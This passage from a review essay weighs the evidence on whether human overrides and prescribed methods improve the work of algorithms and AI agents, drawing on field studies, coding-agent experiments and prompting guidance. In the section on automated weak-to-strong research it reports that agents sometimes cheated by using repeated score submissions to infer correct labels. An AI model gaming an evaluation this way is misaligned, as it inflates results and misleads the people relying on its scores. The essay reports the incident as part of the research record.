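Price overrides also helped in some cases and did harm in others. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) found this in two field experiments covering about 700,000 products at Zalando, an online retailer whose managers can replace the prices its algorithms set. The researchers could predict which overrides were likely to help.

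In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. This is nearly the reverse of directive oversight, in which a person prescribes the method. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2022), Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that the departures increased packing time. Packers may depart more often when a package is awkward to pack, which would make a simple comparison of packing times misleading.

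Sun and colleagues distinguish departures from the algorithm's instructions that are based on information from those caused by complexity. A packer might know that a soft item will squeeze into a small gap, and so find a better solution than the algorithm's. Another might use a larger box because the prescribed arrangement is too fiddly.

### Experiments that combine people and AI

Laboratory experiments cover a wider range of tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In many of these, a person sees an AI system's answer before making the final decision, and so can override it.

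On average, the combination of human and AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This is a demanding comparison. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI system 85% and the two together 80%, the AI has helped the doctor, but the combination counts as a loss. That loss would still matter to an employer choosing between giving the doctor the final say and fully automating the decision.

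Human-AI combinations lost performance in decision tasks, such as classifying an image. They did significantly better in creation tasks, such as writing a piece of text, than in decision tasks, but there were few creation experiments and the gain in them was not clearly different from zero. An AI agent's work often resembles creating something more than making a single decision. But two partners can create something by doing different parts of it, so this result doesn't show that the person should tell the AI how to do its part.

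Human-AI combinations also tended to gain when the human alone beat the AI, and to lose when the AI alone beat the human. AI systems have improved greatly since June 2023, so the AI alone now beats the human on more tasks. If the pattern still holds, giving a person the final say will lower performance more often than it did in these experiments.

### Information the algorithm lacks

The usual argument for overrides is that people know things the algorithm doesn't, such as a competitor's plan to close a shop. A person can also help without such information by correcting an algorithm whose forecasts are consistently too high or too low. After that correction, further adjustments help only if they use new information, and even then they may do harm.

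Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, set out the condition. Let ε be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let η be the manager's adjustment. The error after the adjustment is ε + η, and its variance is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The adjustment always adds var(η), because human judgements vary for reasons unrelated to demand. It reduces the total only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). To achieve this, the manager has to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low, reliably enough to outweigh the added noise.

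Suppose the algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units and the manager's adjustments have a standard deviation of 6. If the adjustments are unrelated to the errors, the variance of the forecast errors rises from 100 to 136. The variance stays at 100 if the correlation between adjustments and errors is −0.3. At −0.2 it is 112, so a manager who knows something useful still makes the forecasts worse.

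Managers could avoid much of this harm by adjusting the algorithm's decisions only when they have information it lacks, but people don't seem to be good at this. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time. For example, a planner who always moves halfway from the algorithm's forecast towards a personal guess moves too little when the guess is based on real information and too far when it isn't.

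Evidence from companies is similar. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Planners' adjustments to the algorithms' forecasts typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Fildes and his colleagues found weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the algorithm lacked, and concluded that planners often responded to irrelevant cues.

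A company can test whether its experts have such information. The method in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), by Alur, Raghavan and Shah, starts with cases the algorithm can't distinguish. For example, 200 products might have the same price and sales history, and all have a forecast of 500 units. If the ones a planner expects to sell best do sell best, the planner is using information the algorithm isn't. If the planner's expectations have no relation to sales within the group, there is little reason to allow overrides for those products.

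### Asking for the information instead

A company can also ask people for what they know and use their answers as an input to the algorithm, which still makes the final forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares two ways of asking. People can give their own forecast, or they can say how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that only they have.

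For example, suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 500 units, and a planner knows about a promotion that should add 100. The planner also misreads the sales history and thinks ordinary demand is 540. The planner would then forecast 640, and nobody could tell how much of the extra 140 was knowledge and how much was error. Asking the planner only how much to add for information the algorithm lacks would get the answer 100, which excludes the error.

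Ibrahim and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the second question leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors. The advantage is largest when people inconsistently use data the algorithm already has, and smaller when they misjudge the private information. For the payment test, an engineer could similarly tell the agent that the provider treats each new identification number as a new purchase, without telling it how to fix the code.

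Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele tested letting merchants at a spare-parts retailer change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, which then calculated how much to stock. They report that this raised profits by 4.92% compared with full automation. The adjustments added 2,361 to the variance of the forecasts, but they tended to offset the algorithm's errors (their covariance was −2,065, which counts twice in the total), so the total variance fell by about 1,768.

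The contrast with the 5.77% loss in the 2020 experiment suggests that people do better when they change an algorithm's inputs than when they replace its decisions. But the 2020 experiment covered only products that the tool had marked for removal, so the two studies differed in more than the kind of override.

The top tenth of the 17,476 products, ranked by gross margin, accounted for about two-thirds of the net benefit. Some adjustments to low-margin products reduced profits. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products in both the high-margin and low-margin groups.

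At Alibaba, Sun and colleagues wrote a new algorithm that uses packers' past behaviour to predict when they are likely to switch to a larger box, and changes its instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then assigned orders at random to the new algorithm or the old one. The researchers found that, for the targeted packages, the new algorithm cut the rate of switching from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time by 4.5%.

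## What happens when an AI agent is given a written procedure?

Written procedures are easier to test than a manager's overrides because researchers can run a language-model agent on the same task with and without the procedure. In the experiments so far, instructions about method have rarely raised the success rates of strong agents and have often made the work more expensive. However, a weaker model nearly doubled its success rate when the software around it required it to keep a plan. Many of these experiments changed other things along with the method, such as the background information the agent received, so they provide limited evidence about directive oversight.

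### A fixed workflow for research agents

The most direct report of harm concerns agents that do AI research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a team of agents they built at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model using only a weaker, error-prone model as its teacher. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

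The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered". Let W be the accuracy of the weak teacher and S the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. Let M be the strong model's accuracy when it learns from the weak teacher, using whatever training method the agent has devised. The score is

(M − W) / (S − W)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a training method that gets it to 75% scores 0.75.

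The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked in parallel, shared their findings on a forum, and could copy each other's code.

The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 compares the agents with two researchers who did the work themselves, so it shows how capable the agents were at this task, not the effect of directing them. It probably also overstates the agents' ability, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and sometimes cheated by using the scores to work out the correct labels. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

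While developing the system, Wen and colleagues tried making the agents follow a fixed cycle of proposing ideas, writing a plan, writing the code, running a quick test, running the full training and analysing the results. The agents did worse than with no workflow. The researchers attribute this to the cycle pushing agents into full training before they had checked an idea's premise with a small experiment.

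The evidence that the workflow did harm comes from Wen and colleagues' development logs. They give no scores for this comparison, so readers can't tell how much harm it did. They caution that they haven't validated the result at full scale, though the pattern was consistent across many runs. Developers often change several parts of a system between runs, so the fixed cycle may not account for all of the difference.

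In another development test, Claude generated a large pool of specific research ideas before the work began. The agents did much worse with these ideas than when they developed their own from loosely worded directions. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but didn't work, and the agents used computing time on them when they could otherwise have changed direction after the first bad results. Because a model wrote the ideas, the test is weak evidence about the quality of human ones. It does suggest that even a capable planner gets worse results by settling on specific ideas before anyone has run an experiment.

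Yet some direction helped. In a full-scale comparison, one team of nine agents started with no assigned directions, while each agent in a second team started with a different, loosely worded one. The second team improved faster and reached a higher final score. The researchers sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as data filtering and self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions). Agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few of these families, while those with assigned directions stayed more spread out.

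An agent told to look into data filtering, for example, would still have to invent the filter, design the experiments and decide when to give up. Operators in OPS-USERS gave the drones similar help by picking an area to search and leaving the route to the software.

The benefit is less certain than a comparison of 18 agents might suggest, because the researchers in effect compared two teams. Agents on the same team read each other's findings, so a lucky discovery by one could have improved the results of all nine.

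### Starting from a human researcher's idea

A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), tested human ideas with more repetition. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to correct bad behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), in small language models. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one problem for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and received a score.

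The score combines three to five tests of the same behaviour. For each test, the researchers measured the new method's improvement over the untrained model as a share of the largest improvement possible, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieves 80%, 50% and 20% of the possible improvement on three tests scores the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 43%. A method that leaves any one test unimproved scores zero, so an agent cannot score well by concentrating on the easiest test.

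Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The researchers then started each of 30 runs with one of these ideas, and compared them with 30 runs on the same problems in which the agents chose their own starting points. The two sets of runs performed about equally well.

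This result shows neither benefit nor harm. Agents had instructions to implement the human idea faithfully and then improve it, and they could bring in other ideas whenever they liked. The prompt described the human idea as "the starting point and the thing to beat, not a cage". Agents could switch to a different approach if it clearly won after a fair trial. A poor idea could therefore waste only part of a run, and agents that had to keep to the idea might have done worse.

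The ideas were expensive, though. Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour, so an idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, so $1,200 would pay for about 300 hours, more than a team of five agents uses in a full 48-hour run.

The results may have been similar partly because the agents could find comparable ideas by themselves. All the teams read a survey of existing research before they started. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent-devised method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

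Chen and colleagues also tested whether it helps to give each agent on a team a different human idea. They used one problem, stopping a model from complying with harmful requests disguised by "jailbreaks", and ran three kinds of team seven times each. One kind had no human idea, one had a single idea shared by all five agents, and one had a different idea for each agent. The results did not clearly differ, though the teams without human ideas did slightly better.

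The five ideas made the teams' work more varied at first. The researchers measured variety in bits of entropy, a scale on which 0 means all recent proposals belong to one family of methods and 3 means they are spread evenly over eight. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, and teams that shared one idea started at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4.

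This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that separate starting points help. The later result is better supported for its own task, because the researchers repeated each condition seven times. But they also used a newer model, a literature survey, and detailed ideas instead of loose directions, any of which could have made separate starting points less valuable. Variety may also matter less for this kind of work. Across all ten problems in the study, scores kept rising while the variety of the agents' ideas stayed flat or declined slightly.

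Restricting which ideas agents could use may even have helped in one case. In two extra runs, agents could train a model only with methods that another model had rated as surprising. The best score for sycophancy rose from 23% to 34%, while the best score for power-seeking stayed at 41%. In simulated conversations not used in the search, the surprising method was much better for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy. Each problem had only one restricted run, so chance could explain much of this.

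Even the agents without a human idea followed a routine. The harness had them read the survey and the current rankings, search the web, compare several candidate methods, and write a short paper about the best one. A monitoring program then had to approve the code before training could begin. This routine resembles the fixed cycle that did harm in the earlier project, yet the agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had proposed one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues also didn't test the agents without the routine, so it may still have made their results worse. A rigid cycle is probably less harmful when a full trial takes only half an hour.

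### Instruction files for coding agents

Most people who write procedures for agents are software developers, who often put them in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 public projects have one. For the online shop, such a file might describe where the checkout code is. It might also direct the agent's method by naming the program to use for installing other software and telling the agent to run the payment tests first.

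In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help coding agents. They gave four agents 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 newer tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had already written instruction files. Each agent attempted every task without a file and with one written by a model. For the newer tasks, each agent also made an attempt with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed a set of tests.

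| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 300 | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| Written by a model | 138 | −2 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | 138 | +2.4 points | 0.21 | +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, but the files made the work about a fifth more expensive. By the distinctions in the first section, this evidence suggests that the files added cost and left the results about the same.

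The developers' files may still have a modest benefit. A gain of 2.4 points with a p-value of 0.21 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to +6 points, and a company might pay 19% more for six extra successes per hundred tasks. The developers' files also did better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, and the difference would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

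The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a program for installing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Agents with files also ran more tests, and searched and read more of the code, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Many files included an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

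Gloaguen and colleagues tested method direction mixed with other content. The developers' files averaged 641 words and combined background information, style rules, and instructions about tools and testing. Removing particular kinds of content from the model-written files made no difference to the results. But the researchers measured success only by whether the code worked. A team may want an agent to use uv, or to name variables in a certain way, for reasons the tests don't cover. The researchers accept that instruction files are useful for specifying such unusual practices.

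A smaller experiment also found no clear effect. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on tasks from three Python projects. The agents worked without a context file, with the whole file always in view, or with notes organized by topic that they could look up. Each agent attempted each task three times under each condition. The table shows how many attempts passed.

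| Agent | No file | Whole file in view | Notes to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (15 tasks) | 24 of 45 | 25 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Codex (17 tasks) | 30 of 51 | 29 of 51 | 27 of 51 |

These results add little to the case against instruction files, because the experiment could have missed a large effect. Khatri calculates that a design with 17 tasks would detect a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. Adding new tasks would help much more than repeating the same ones, since most tasks were so easy that the agent always passed or so hard that it always failed.

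Khatri found that in several attempts that nearly passed, the agent had the facts it needed but made a mistake in design or detailed reasoning. For example, one task required software to renew a login credential before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a failure and then tried again. A general guide to the project wouldn't have corrected that mistake. When Khatri reran two of the near misses 36 times in total, adding a file or notes never turned a task an agent had been failing into one it passed.

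One sentence in a file does seem to have saved time. The developers of opshin, a specialised programming tool, warn in their file that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with the file, and 1.7 times with the notes. The average time per attempt fell by about 24%, from 2,689 seconds to 2,066 with the file and 2,032 with the notes. The time comparison covered only five tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. The benefit is still plausible, because the warning gave the agent a fact it would otherwise have learned only by waiting, and let it decide what to do.

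Khatri cites an experiment by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md instruction files reduced both agents' running time and the amount of text they produced. Gloaguen and colleagues found instead that instruction files increased costs, so the files may save money on some projects and waste it on others.

### Requiring a plan

A harness can also direct an agent's method by requiring certain steps or offering only certain tools. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose components they could change one at a time. They tested it on 500 software repairs from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench.

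One component of the harness required the model to write a plan before acting, gave it a tool for updating the plan, and showed it the current plan at every turn. The researchers then removed this component and ran the tasks again. The table shows the results for the software repairs. The first three models belong to one family, and the number after each name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that a model learns in training.

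| Model | Success without plan | Success with plan | Cost per task without plan | Cost per task with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 128B | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

The smallest model benefited greatly from having to plan, and its improvement is the only significant difference in success in the table. Without the plan, 69% of its runs ended before it had changed any code, compared with 28% with the plan.

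For the two strongest models, the plan mainly saved money. With it, they took about a quarter fewer turns, mostly because they did less checking after making a repair. Dividing the cost per task by the success rate gives a cost per successful repair of $3.54 with the plan and $4.88 without it for the 550B model, and $4.58 and $6.74 for the Mistral model.

Both models also scored 0.4 to 2.3 points lower with the plan on both benchmarks. None of these drops was significant, but scores fell in all four comparisons, and some of the checks the models skipped may have been useful. A developer might accept that risk to save money, but might prefer to pay for the extra checks if every repair has to work.

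This was a mild form of method direction, since the model wrote the plan and could revise it. In the payment test, the equivalent would be telling the agent to write down its steps and keep them up to date, without giving it the six steps. The results don't cover plans supplied by a person, but they show that a required step can make a strong agent's work cheaper. Giving an agent more to follow therefore doesn't have to raise costs the way the instruction files did.

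Fan and colleagues also varied the models' tools. Normally, the models had special tools for reading, searching and editing files, as well as bash, a program that runs typed commands. In another condition, they had to do nearly everything through bash.

The restriction to bash raised the 550B model's success rate on software repairs from 65.8% to 69.4% and cut its cost by 53%, because the model tended to combine several operations in one command. The Mistral model's success rate on the same repairs fell from 68.6% to 45.4%, and about a third of its runs ended without changing any file. On the command-line tasks, the Mistral model did 6.7 points better with bash alone, but the difference was not significant. A standing instruction to "use only bash", written after testing one model, could seriously harm another model's results, even if the two models have similar success rates.

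### What developers advise

The companies that make these models used to recommend detailed procedures. OpenAI's April 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1 included a sample prompt for software repairs, with an eight-step workflow and instructions to plan before each use of a tool and reflect afterwards.

The company's advice for later models is nearly the opposite. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends describing the desired outcome and avoiding step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". It says older prompts often specified too much of the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track, and warns that the same prompts can narrow a newer model's search or make its answers mechanical. The change fits the finding that required planning raised the success of the weakest model but not of the strongest.

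The guide advises against prompting a customer-service agent to inspect one thing, then another, compare every field, think through all the exceptions, choose a tool, use it, and explain the whole process to the customer. It recommends instead telling the agent to resolve the customer's issue and listing what counts as success. For example, the agent must base its decision on the available policy and account data, and must complete any permitted action before it replies. The agent still decides what to look at first.

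OpenAI included test results in its guidance for the next model, GPT-5.6. *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026), a blog post for Codex users, reports that leaner system prompts improved scores by 10–15% in the company's internal tests of coding agents. (A system prompt is the standing text a model receives before the user's request.) The leaner prompts also reduced the number of tokens, the small units of text that models process, by 41–66%, and cut costs by 33–67%.

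The 10–15% could be percentage points or a proportion of the original score. An agent that originally succeeded at 60% of its tasks would now succeed at 70–75% on the first reading and 66–69% on the second. Either would mean the longer prompts did substantial harm, much more than Gloaguen and colleagues found for instruction files.

Anthropic made an even larger cut but reported a smaller effect. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding tests. This suggests that most of the old prompt no longer helped on those tests, but doesn't show that the prompt did harm. Anthropic gives no scores or margin of error, so a small loss or gain could have gone unnoticed.

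Shortening a prompt usually removes more than method steps. Anthropic removed examples of tool use and repetitions that had helped earlier models remember instructions. It also removed rules about the finished work, such as a default against writing comments in code, which it replaced with an instruction to match the comments, names and style of the surrounding code. Both the old rule and its replacement set a standard for the result, and neither specifies what the agent should do first.

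Anthropic moved some of the method instructions, those on reviewing and verifying code, out of the system prompt and into "skills", sets of instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. An agent might therefore follow much the same procedure as before when a task calls for it. The company also found that the old instructions sometimes conflicted. For example, one request could include instructions both to leave documentation "as appropriate" and not to add comments. A better score after cutting instructions could come from removing such a contradiction, even if each instruction would have been harmless by itself.

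For these reasons, the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence about long prompts than about method direction. A test of method direction would need a goal-only condition that removes only the method steps.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work. It suggests removing old instructions if the model does better without them, but gives no figures. It still recommends some procedures, such as telling the model to check its work at regular intervals during long tasks.

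A bad instruction may also do more harm with newer models, because they follow instructions better. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to the contents of skills and files such as AGENTS.md. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may cause it to pause and leave work unfinished. OpenAI strongly recommends checking these files, and suggests telling the model that the user's instructions take priority over a skill's. It also suggests asking the model to quote the instruction that made it stop, which would help a developer find an outdated step that an earlier model had ignored.

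OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, recommends that for unsupervised work people specify the outcome and the decisions that need their input. Its sample prompts are still long. One for coding tells the model to reuse existing functions where possible, avoid unnecessary layers of code, and write new tests only when the user asks for them, the project requires them, or existing tests would miss a particular fault. These instructions restrict how the agent may write the code but leave it to find the fault and choose the order of its work.

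## What happens when people redirect an AI agent during its work?

A message to a working agent may give it new information, change its goal or change its method. Suppose the agent is halfway through the payment problem. "The provider treats every new identification number as a new purchase" is new information. "Also refund the customers who have already paid twice" changes the goal. "Stop reading the retry code and raise the time limit" changes the method.

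Only the last kind of message, which changes the agent's method, is directive oversight, but most experiments have tested the other two. In those experiments, language models often did much worse just because they received part of the task late. In the experiment that comes closest to testing a changed method, users improved one flawed plan and made good plans worse.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

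Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks either all at once or in pieces. In one task, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must calculate how long he needs to collect 60. When the task comes in pieces, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals about one fact per message. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three.

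The researchers ran 600 such instructions ten times for each model and condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Models scored 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The table shows scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models they tested.

| Task | All at once | Same pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
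| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table of data | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The middle column shows that the rewording caused little of the decline. The piecemeal condition even gave models an advantage, because they could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

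The models' reliability fell more than their ability. Their scores in good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16% on average, but the gap between good runs and bad ones (the 10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to answer too early, make assumptions about missing details, and then build on their own wrong answers.

Those wrong answers still hurt the model's performance after it had all the facts. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 76.6 when the user ended the conversation by restating everything in one message, and 90.9 when the conversation began with the same list of facts. An engineer who has explained a task badly may therefore do better to start a new session with a complete description than to keep correcting the old one.

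This experiment tested the effect of giving the model information about the goal late. The simulated user wanted the same thing throughout and never told the model how to work. In the payment test, the equivalent would be an engineer mentioning only after the first attempted fix that customers must pay exactly once.

More recent experiments also found this loss. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models did worse with piecemeal instructions, and the models that scored highest with complete instructions did not always lose the least. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar loss on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model could look up documents.

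*Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75–100% of the lost performance by having models train themselves to handle piecemeal instructions. The models included OLMo-2-13B and Phi-4-14B, which are small by current standards, and the smallest model became worse at handling complete instructions. The result suggests that the loss comes largely from how models are trained, so the 39% figure is a poor guide to how a newer agent would behave.

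Telling users to explain everything at the start would only partly solve the problem, because people often don't know what they want until they see a draft. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the source of each requirement in 638 real conversations between people and chatbots. When they examined a sample of 30 requirements that users had added, they found that 60% were responses to something the chatbot had produced.

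### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, sometimes for several minutes. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models partway through this working, inserted a message, and let them continue.

Some messages updated the problem. The researchers had altered each problem beforehand so that the update would restore the original. In one problem, the model starts by looking for the smallest perimeter of a triangle with two sides of 10 units. The update changes the sides to 8 units and asks for the largest perimeter. These updates mixed corrected information with changed goals, and none prescribed a method.

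Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. The researchers attribute roughly 80% of the errors to what they call self-doubt, in which the model expresses doubt that the update is right and continues solving the old problem. For example, one model repeatedly mentioned that the original statement had given a different range of scores.

The researchers inserted a sentence after the update, in the model's own voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This eliminated the loss on two sets of easier mathematics problems and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. With the added sentence, continuing from the interrupted work usually took less computing than starting again. Much of the harm therefore came from how the model treated the update.

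Another message asked the model to answer faster. This is the nearest the experiment came to directing the method, since it left the problem unchanged and asked the model to think less. It could also count as a time constraint. The message made little difference on easy problems, but accuracy on hard ones fell by up to 30%.

Most of that loss came from models that stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which the researchers call panic. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did this on 30.5% of competition mathematics problems when the request came 30% of the way through its reasoning, but on only 4.6% when it came at 90%. A larger version of the model did this more often.

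The experiment covered only open models, because companies don't let outsiders edit the hidden reasoning of their commercial ones. To approximate the test on a commercial model, the researchers turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and had it write out its working in its answer. The same failures appeared, but the model performed far below its normal ability, so this is weak evidence about current commercial systems. The models also worked on single problems without tools, whereas a coding agent can receive a message between two actions and check it against the code.

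*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) extends this kind of test to agents that use websites. In 165 tasks, such as shopping or editing a code project, a simulated user adds to the request, revises it or withdraws part of it while the agent is working. All three change what the user wants, so this benchmark also doesn't test changes of method.

### Keeping the work that is still valid

An agent that receives a message partway through a task has to decide how much of its work to keep. If it keeps too much, it may go on solving the old problem, as the reasoning models did, but if it discards everything, it has to repeat work it could have kept.

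Apodex (2026) describes how Apodex 1.1, a model and the system that runs it, handles messages that people send during a task. A message about evidence, priorities or method stays within the current task as long as the requested result is the same. A message that materially changes the goal or what the agent must deliver starts a new task, though the agent can reuse any work that is still valid. The software passes the message to the model before its next action and records which files and results depend on which others, so it can discard only what the message affects.

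Suppose the payment agent has reproduced the double charge, then written and tested its own retry code. The engineer now tells it to use the shop's existing retry library. The agent can still use its record of the double charge, but it has to replace its retry code and repeat the tests that depended on it.

Apodex trained the model on examples of complete tasks, including recovery from failed actions and coordination between several agents. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to improve the model's decisions over long tasks. The company's main results are scores for finished work in fields such as finance and science, so they don't isolate the benefit of handling messages this way. The rule would make following a bad method less wasteful, but it wouldn't protect an agent from the method itself.

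### Letting users edit the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested changes of method more directly. The researchers asked 248 people to complete six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit-card bill, with an agent that wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation.

The researchers let some participants add, delete, split or rewrite steps in the plan before the agent started. Independently of that, they let some participants intervene during execution by approving each action, giving feedback on it, or choosing a different one themselves. The goal was the same for everyone. The researchers picked three tasks for which the agent's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. The table shows how often the final result was right.

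| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Edits plan | Joins execution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit-card payment | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
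| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly. Success rates were lower on five of the six tasks when people edited the plan but did not join the execution. Across both groups that could edit plans, the loss was significant only for the alarm task, and the gain only for the currency exchange. Editing also lowered the quality of all three correct plans, which the researchers had scored at 5 out of 5, to averages between 4.3 and 4.8.

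The participants seem to have had trouble telling good plans from bad ones. Depending on the flawed plan, about 80% to 97% of those who could not edit plans said they trusted it to produce the right outcome. The flawed plans were tidy and covered most of what the user had asked for, so they looked much like the correct ones. Yet 104 of the 121 participants who could edit plans changed at least one. A person who can't find the faults in a plan has little to gain by editing it, and each edit may introduce a new fault.

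The one clear gain from editing depended on a limit in the software. The currency plan combined two transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it missed the second. Some participants noticed this and split the step. An agent that could take several actions per step would not have needed the help.

Results for the trip to Japan improved significantly when participants joined the execution. The agent had a correct plan but often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and some participants caught the mistake by comparing its choice with what the task asked for. This is closer to enforcing the goal than to prescribing a method. Participants could catch the error by watching the agent work but not by editing the plan in advance, because the error didn't exist until the agent made its choice.

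Participants involved in both stages reported a higher mental workload, and those who took part in a stage were less confident in its outcome.

These percentages are poor predictions for current agents. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which often failed to carry out even a correct plan, and the participants were online workers with a short tutorial. A stronger agent would probably write more correct plans, so users would have fewer faults to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse. Its plans would also be harder for a novice to judge, though an experienced engineer editing a software plan might do much better than these participants.

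### Agents that ask for help

People can avoid some needless interventions by letting the agent decide when it needs help. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) built an agent for the computer game Minecraft that asks a human expert for help after it has failed repeatedly. Ten experienced players each helped it through 15 tasks.

The experts' advice mixed facts about the game with instructions on method. An expert might tell the agent that it needs a pickaxe to mine stone, which is a fact, or that it should dig down to find stone, which is a method. The study therefore shows the value of expert help as a whole, but not how much of that value came from each kind of advice.

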